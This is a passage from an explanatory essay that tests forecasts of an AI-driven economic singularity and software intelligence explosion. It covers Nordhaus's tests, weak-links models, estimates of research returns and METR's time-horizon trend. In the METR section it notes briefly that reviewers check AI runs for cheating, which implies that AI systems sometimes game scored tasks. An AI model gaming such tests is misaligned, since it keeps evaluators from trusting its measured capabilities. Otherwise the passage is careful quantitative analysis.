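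The elasticity matters most, and the data do not determine it. For 1948–2014, Nordhaus estimates 1.08 if technical progress favours neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. The same American data can therefore imply either take-off (an elasticity above 1) or stagnation (below 1), depending on that assumption. For information capital alone, his estimates are above 1 for 1929–2015, but his estimate for computers since 2000 is only 0.6.

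To get dates from the third and fifth tests, Nordhaus extends their trends to 80 percent, because growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about that level. Capital's share would reach 80 percent in 2100, plus or minus 20 years. He gives no exact year for information's share of the capital stock, but at its 1960–2012 pace it would reach 80 percent in about 2150. Passing these two tests is not strong evidence for a Singularity. Capital's measured share can rise because housing becomes more expensive or because statisticians misclassify some income, so the hypothesis could easily have passed that test even if it were false.

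The sixth test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of Silicon Valley's progress. Businesses buy about three quarters of information technology. If an airline's computers improved faster than statisticians recorded, the airline would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no general jump outside the computer industry.

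Consumer purchases are harder to check. They make up about 2.5 percent of the economy, and Nordhaus calculates that understating productivity growth in that part by 10 percentage points a year would lower measured overall growth by only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, a quarter of the 1.0 percent he reports for productivity growth. Mismeasurement could therefore matter more than he thought, although an error of that size could not conceal growth anywhere near 20 percent.

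### The same tests with data to 2023

Nordhaus wanted his tests to be repeated as new data came in. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses official American data through 2023, which is enough to repeat the main tests.

Capital received 42.0 percent of private business income in 2023. If its share keeps rising at the pace Nordhaus measured, it will reach 80 percent in about 2104, slightly later than he projected. Productivity grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, not much above the 1.0 percent of 2000–2014. However, a 73-year average cannot show whether growth picked up at the end.

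The figures for computing have moved against the hypothesis. The share of business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power increased enormously over the same period, so its price must have fallen fast enough to outweigh the increase, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. In Nordhaus's take-off scenario, the share would instead have risen towards 100 percent.

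Newer estimates of the elasticity also tend to be below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many studies, with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and two other recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. On that evidence, Nordhaus's first test, which had an ambiguous result, now looks closer to a failure.

All these data come from before AI agents did much of programmers' work. A lasting rise after 2023 in the share of income that goes to computing would be a notable reversal, because it would mean businesses were finding new uses for computing faster than its price was falling.

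### Would a sudden take-off show early signs?

Robin Hanson, who had described economic history as a series of growth phases, largely accepted Nordhaus's conclusion. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He added that other economic models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

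A commenter on Overcoming Bias estimated how much cheaper computing could add to economic growth. The commenter valued 10^18 calculations a second, Nordhaus's estimate of what a human brain performs, at $1,000 a year. If $1,000 buys that much computing in 20 years and the world spends $1 trillion on it, the computers add $1 trillion to annual output. If the price drops to $1 over the next ten years, the same spending adds $1 quadrillion, and world output grows by far more than 20 percent a year during that decade. Another commenter objected that calculations might lose value as they became plentiful. The first commenter replied that their value could hardly fall by half every year, which is roughly what it would take to cancel the growth in computing. Jones and Tonetti's data suggest that their value can fall that fast. If the amount of computing doubles in a year while its share of income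 falls, each calculation has lost nearly half its value.

The same commenter made a better point using lilies that double every year. When they cover 1 percent of a pond, many models fit the data so far, but the pond is full about seven years later. Suppose, similarly, that an AI industry makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth stays below 3 percent for the first four years, reaches about 7 percent in the seventh and passes 20 percent in the tenth. An economist who extrapolated from the first four years would have put the Singularity many decades away.

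Nordhaus expected the replacement of workers to "flash warning signals" long before it was complete. It does so in his model because machines improve at a constant rate and capital takes decades to accumulate. A take-off that began with AI systems improving their own software might give much less notice. If there was a 90% chance that the 2023 statistics would look normal even with a sudden take-off coming in the 2030s, the fact that they do look normal should lower the odds of that take-off by only a tenth. The results are much stronger evidence against a slow take-off driven by capital, which should have been visible by now.

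One reply is that even a software-led Singularity has to reach the rest of the economy before it counts as a break in human history. Nordhaus insists that economists weight each kind of progress by what people pay for its results, and by that standard the tests show that no economic take-off was well advanced by 2023. They are weaker evidence about the next twenty years. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly accepted the results as evidence against an early Singularity but objected that they rest on a small amount of short-term data. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* also finds that economic considerations are not a good reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century.

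### Weak links

An elasticity below 1 rules out a take-off in Nordhaus's model, but in Jones and Tonetti's model growth can still explode if machines eventually take over every task. Their model divides production into many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Within a single task, machines can replace people completely once they become cheaper. The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3, so the scarcest ones, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold back total output.

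The model explains why computers have had less effect on growth than their own progress would suggest. Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Making all the cognitive work that people could do remotely at a computer infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti put that work at a third of the economy.

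These small numbers depend on the value of σ and on the formula's assumption that displaced workers stay idle. If σ were 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output instead of raising it by 19 percent. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by nearly 80 percent. That would still be a single jump rather than an explosion, because the tasks that only people could do would continue to limit output.

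Jones and Tonetti forecast growth with a model in which automation produces ideas as well as goods. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth speeds up slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in about 2060. Even in that extreme case, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

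The forecasts rest on a fragile measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing. By this measure, American businesses automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti infer from this rate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were half as high, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points, and we could learn little from the history about how much automation contributes to growth. The paper is also marked as a preliminary draft. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which AI raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after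 2100.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result.

### Feedback between sectors

Weak links slow growth, but research in one field can speed up research in others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several kinds of research and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology in one sector helps researchers in another. For example, faster chips help people who write AI software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

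Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. This can happen even if neither loop is strong enough alone, as with the two laboratories in Burtsev's model. If a 10 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 6 percent through better research tools and 5 percent through larger research budgets, the next improvement totals 11 percent, and each round is larger than the one before.

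In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions and does not establish that the real feedback loops are strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in its own model with economic feedback, as future work.

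The forecasts differ enough for later data to separate them:

| Forecast | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | No growth above 20% a year until about 2100 | Growth above 20% decades earlier |
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues past trends | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Sustained growth well above 2.5% before then |
| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy resembles the computer industry | Infinite income in about 2060 | Ordinary growth in the late 2050s |
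| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Slower growth in 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years of full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere | Ordinary growth six years after both conditions hold |

The forecast by Davidson and colleagues could be tested earliest, but its six-year period starts only when software research is fully automated, and people could argue for years about whether that has happened.

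Both models also suggest that economists could track how fast machines take over the tasks people still do, even before output speeds up. At 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, machines would need about 40 years to take over half of them. At 4.2 percent, Jones and Tonetti's figure for the computer industry, they would need about 16 years. A rise well beyond 4.2 percent across many industries would be evidence for a fast take-off, even if total output were still growing normally. If the rate stayed near 2 percent after AI had taken over software research, that would suggest that weak links were still limiting growth.

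## Estimating whether AI research can feed on itself

An intelligence explosion would start inside AI laboratories, well before it appeared in economic statistics, and researchers have tried to estimate from the record of AI progress whether one could happen. They focus on the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. This is the most precise version of Good's idea, and in its simplest form it depends on whether one ratio is above 1.

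AI can already improve AI to some extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Hardly anyone disputes that this feedback exists, but researchers disagree about how much further improvement each improvement brings.

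### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The usual starting point is Charles Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, with A as software efficiency. Dividing both sides by A turns it into an equation for the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β).

As before, L is research labour, δ is its productivity, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve the software at half the earlier percentage rate once A has quadrupled.

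Suppose that people do the research, and that their numbers grow just fast enough to keep A growing at a steady rate. L^λ then has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β = r.

This ratio is the returns to research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

If AI systems do the research on a fixed amount of hardware, C, then L = CA and the growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β). The earlier condition for hyperbolic growth, λ > β, is the same as r > 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, so efficiency keeps growing but its growth rate falls.

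Most work on returns to research uses r for λ/β, but Ord uses it for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β, written p here. Because p − 1 = β(r − 1), p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, but the same r can go with different values of p. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but p is 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. If efficiency starts out growing 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 20 years in the first case and 100 years in the second. An estimate of r alone can therefore be enough to tell whether the loop explodes, but not how fast.

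### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort in the United States grew by 5.15 percent a year, while total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41 percent. The paper's central estimate of β, which assumes no duplicated effort, is 3.1, so r is about 0.32. If AI software had returns that low, each doubling of its efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last, and the loop would soon die out.

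Thorstad's figures for computer chips come from the same research, but in them effort rises by only about 15 percent per doubling, which corresponds to a β of 0.2 and an r of about 5. Whether AI research can feed on itself therefore depends on how much harder ideas get to find.

The estimate for the whole economy is also less certain than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho refitted Jones's equation to the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that the 67 years of data contain only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. A more likely explanation for this result is that the measure of research is poor, since Bloom and colleagues calculated it by dividing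 spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of highly educated men.

### Estimates for software

The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, counting every 99 points as a halving of the computing needed for the same strength of play. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where contributors try out proposed changes. The best fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

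A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55/23, or 2.4, which is almost three times the careful estimate and above 1 rather than below it. The shortcut is reliable only if both quantities have settled into steady growth. Researchers have no yearly data for most other software, so they have to assume steady growth.

Erdil and colleagues also checked their result out of sample. They fitted two models, one with research effort and one without, to the first 80 percent of the Stockfish data, then compared how well each predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with research effort as under the one without. This is better evidence than a close fit, though they chose the cut-off so that a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, fell in the earlier part. The larger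 problem for our purposes is that they measured research effort by the number of tests, so 0.83 is mainly the return to running more tests, which takes computers. A software explosion would multiply the researchers while the computers available for testing stayed the same.

In other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress. They combined it with the number of people publishing on the subject and a very broad prior for r, centred on 1. The resulting estimates are educated guesses. For programs that solve logic problems, they based the rate of progress on Moore's law, with its two-year doubling, and one paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. This gave an r of 3.5, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 6.9. For linear programming, a standard method of finding the best plan under constraints, r was 1.08, with a range of 0.2 to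 3.1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the same approach for language models, with the number of published papers as the measure of effort. They also tried a second method based on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT. On a continuous scale, its computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3), and software efficiency across language models grew at 1.1. Giving computing two thirds of the weight and staff one third, r comes to

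1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, compares several estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including two from 2025 reports for Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 by dividing growth rates in several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later settled on 1.2 using computer vision data.

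| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | American economy | 0.32 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
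| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | | 1–4 |

Most central estimates for AI software are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The three estimates for computer vision agree, but they are not fully independent, because Ho worked on two of them and those two use counts from the same database of publications.

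The two figures for language models show how much the estimate depends on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, but including all vision papers would add a lot of research unrelated to language. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

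### Whether scarce computing breaks the loop

Even a reliable r above 1 would not be enough if AI research ran short of something that AI systems cannot supply. Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate. If a laboratory gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, they could think of many more experiments than they could run.

Whitfill and Wu extend Jones's equation by making research effort depend on both labour and research computing. The condition for an explosion then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, the measure Nordhaus used for labour and capital.

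| Elasticity between computing and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1. |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by labour's weight in research. |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so each idea makes the next one easier to find. |

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion is very unlikely, because it would require a β below 0, and then even a fixed staff of human researchers could set one off. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the result depends on labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill set this at one third, so doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware raises research effort by only 26 percent, and an explosion requires r to be above 3. All their central estimates of r are below 3, including the estimate of 1.89 for language models.

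To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Computing and staff are substitutes if companies shift towards computing more than proportionally when it becomes cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If that figure is right, researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing better experiments, and an explosion is possible.

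But experiments may have to grow along with the models. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers at the frontier need tests of nearly frontier size. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The result depends on the unit because the price of a calculation fell, while frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper if computing is measured in calculations, but more expensive if it is measured in experiments.

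The data are not enough to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant. It also makes training computing cancel out of the second calculation. The resulting estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, so a result near zero is unsurprising. The 2.58 estimate is also problematic, because companies expanded their computing enormously during these years, and much of that expansion probably had little to do with the price of computing relative to wages.

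An elasticity below 1 could still allow a large acceleration. Forethought calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. (The weak-links formula from the previous section gives 32 if computing and labour have equal weight.) Ten years of progress would then take four months, although the acceleration would eventually stop. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula allows only a doubling of speed. The size of the possible speedup therefore depends on how far below 1 the elasticity is, and nobody knows that value.

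Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of old data. A company could give randomly chosen research teams different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If small runs are a good guide, or if AI systems become better than people at extrapolating from them, scarce computing matters less. Few organisations could run the full version of the second experiment, because it needs enough chips for a frontier training run.

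### Two conditions instead of one

Another objection to Jones's equation is that it adds up research labour as if quantity could always replace quality. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that is wrong, the equation is also wrong to imply that enough copies of a mediocre AI system would do so.

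Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, while efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Computing here means the computing that runs the AI researchers. As in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. This σ applies to tasks within research and is not the same quantity as Whitfill and Wu's elasticity.

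Two limits on total research follow. Suppose that a laboratory has L human researchers and that its AI systems do the work of X more. Total research then cannot exceed that of L + X people, however many tasks the AI systems can do. It also cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, even if X is unlimited. With σ at 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses, this second limit is about 6 times the output of the human researchers when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent.

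Greater efficiency alone cannot remove the limit set by α. If AI becomes ever cheaper to run but the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks will limit the pace of progress.

Greater capability without greater efficiency is not enough for AI research to feed on itself. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 100. If a new model can handle 99 percent of the tasks but is no more efficient, the laboratory can spread its chips over more tasks, but it still has the labour of only 200 people. Because ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

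Each kind of progress therefore has its own return. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and is close to the r of the earlier estimates. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by α doubles when research effort doubles. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

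### Where 1.07 and 3.45 come from

Tadepalli estimates the returns from six numbers. The growth rates in the table are yearly and continuous, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four earlier estimates |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at leading laboratories |
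| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A study of algorithms and training computing |
| k, which describes how work divides between short and long tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Lengths of METR's test tasks |
| σ, the elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | An economic model of AI automation |

The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research labour:

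0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that would keep progress steady.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 for how quickly the computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test has fallen. The other half is split equally between three studies of training efficiency, with rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The 0.09 comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, and counts only the gains that don't depend on the size of the model. If all four estimates had equal weight, the average would be 0.79 and the efficiency return would be 0.92, which is below the threshold.

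The choice of denominator matters even more. The 0.86 is based on staff growth at the leading laboratories. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 percent a year, and dividing by that rate would give a return of more than 4. Counting computing for experiments as part of research effort would lower the return to 0.80.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks machines can do. Tadepalli infers the share from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Assume that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Assume also that the hours of work in long tasks thin out according to a power law (a Pareto distribution) with exponent k. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work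 that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for 46 percent of its growth. The capability return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

(The rounded inputs give 3.47.) Dividing by 1 − σ raises the return because the tasks still done by humans hold research back less when tasks substitute for one another more easily.

This looks well above 1, but the estimate of k rests on only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's test suite with measured lengths above four hours. METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match the mix of work in a laboratory. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to just under 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks cannot replace one another, has nearly the same effect. Making both changes lowers the return to about 0.5.

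### What the 49 percent means

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions covering the published evidence. An explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

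The middle 95 percent of draws range from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The smaller of the two returns has a median of 0.99, slightly below the threshold even though both baseline figures are above it.

Tadepalli rejects reading the 49 percent figure as the chance of an intelligence explosion. The distributions describe disagreement among published estimates, most of them from before AI did much of the research, and deciding which estimates to include and how to weight them is a matter of judgement. With equal weights for the four efficiency studies, for example, the efficiency return would exceed 1 in roughly 42 percent of draws instead of 56 percent. The simulation also assumes that the model is correct. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a probability of an explosion would have to include the chance that the model is wrong.

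A more useful result is that efficiency is the smaller return in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli also calculated that learning the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24 percent, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

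That makes the hypothesis easier to test, because it identifies the measurement that matters most. AI companies know how much computing their own models need for a fixed set of tasks, and could publish the figures. These would need to cover the same period as the figures for research effort. The efficiency estimate with the most weight now covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff numbers begin in late 2022. Faster efficiency growth would not be enough to support the hypothesis if research effort had grown just as fast.

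### What the model leaves out

The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is computing for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, fixed hardware would stop the loop even if both returns were well above 1. The model also omits the computing needed to train each new system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out a broader model that separately includes human labour, training data, and the computing used for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. A shortage of any one of these could weaken the feedback. Nobody has yet estimated all of these limits together, and doing so would probably lower the 49 percent figure.

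The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. Capability in the model is the share of human tasks that AI can do, so it can never exceed 100 percent. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task, yet some forecasters expect such superhuman research judgement to drive an explosion. The model leaves some tasks to people at every level of technology, so it also can't show what would happen if AI took over research completely. Ord similarly regards Jones's equation with AI labour as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

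Ho and Whitfill also note that Jones's equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden, enormous increase in the number of researchers would bring almost immediate, unlimited progress. In their words, "you couldn't get infinite software progress in five minutes" even with infinitely many Radfords. Someone would still have to run the experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A minimum generation time would remove the finite-time singularity that Tadepalli's equations produce whenever both returns are above 1.

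Finally, the threshold applies to the long run. Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens as technology improves without limit, and assumes that the exponents never change. The data cover a few years, during which researchers made some one-time gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If the remaining ideas are much harder to find, an efficiency return of 1.07 measured today could fall below 1 by the time AI does most of the research.

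## Measuring AI's work on AI research directly

The previous section's estimates of the feedback loop's strength are based on past trends, mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. Researchers have since begun to observe AI's share of the work directly, first by timing test tasks and more recently by studying the companies that build AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

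To measure time horizons, METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a program can score. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI system then tries every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

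chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b),

where T is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half. If H is two hours and b is 1, the system should finish two thirds of one-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks.

A system with a two-hour horizon may not be able to replace two hours of an employee's day. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

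### Whether the horizon is growing faster

METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. METR's later figures show faster growth. The first five rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

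| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original set | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | New, harder tasks | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

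The full table fits a change of pace around 2024 at least as well as it fits continuing acceleration. People often quote only three of its figures, 196, 131 and 110 days, which look like superexponential growth. But changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, even though the two estimates cover the same years and mostly the same models. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. If doubling times were still shrinking, the newest figure should also be the shortest, but METR had already measured 89 days for models since 2024.

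We can also test the trends against data that wasn't used to fit them. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A year later, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 92 hours if it doubled every 89 days. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is well below the fastest trend, but it doesn't show which of the other two fits better, because METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The new tasks may also be harder than old tasks of the same length.

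In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In response, Cotra called the earlier forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure was close to the original median.

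Part of the earlier acceleration may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have risen sharply while their underlying skill improved steadily. This cannot explain the growth from about one hour to 27 hours since then.

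The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and this untested bias could change the doubling time too. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months but a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate.

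A new training method could also have changed the pace of progress without AI speeding up AI research. Companies now use reinforcement learning to reward models for answers that a program can check, which suits coding and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on a fourth, but had too little early data to be sure. A speedup from this method could fade once companies have exhausted its benefits.

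To decide between these explanations, METR would need to run old and new models on one fixed set of long tasks with measured human times. In January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Measuring human times is expensive because having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Detecting acceleration would also take time. Suppose the horizon doubles in 110 days and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. After about 15 months, the horizon would have grown 32-fold, compared with 17-fold under steady exponential growth. These differ by less than a factor of two, so a single measurement as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5 could not distinguish them.

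### Giving AI systems a research problem

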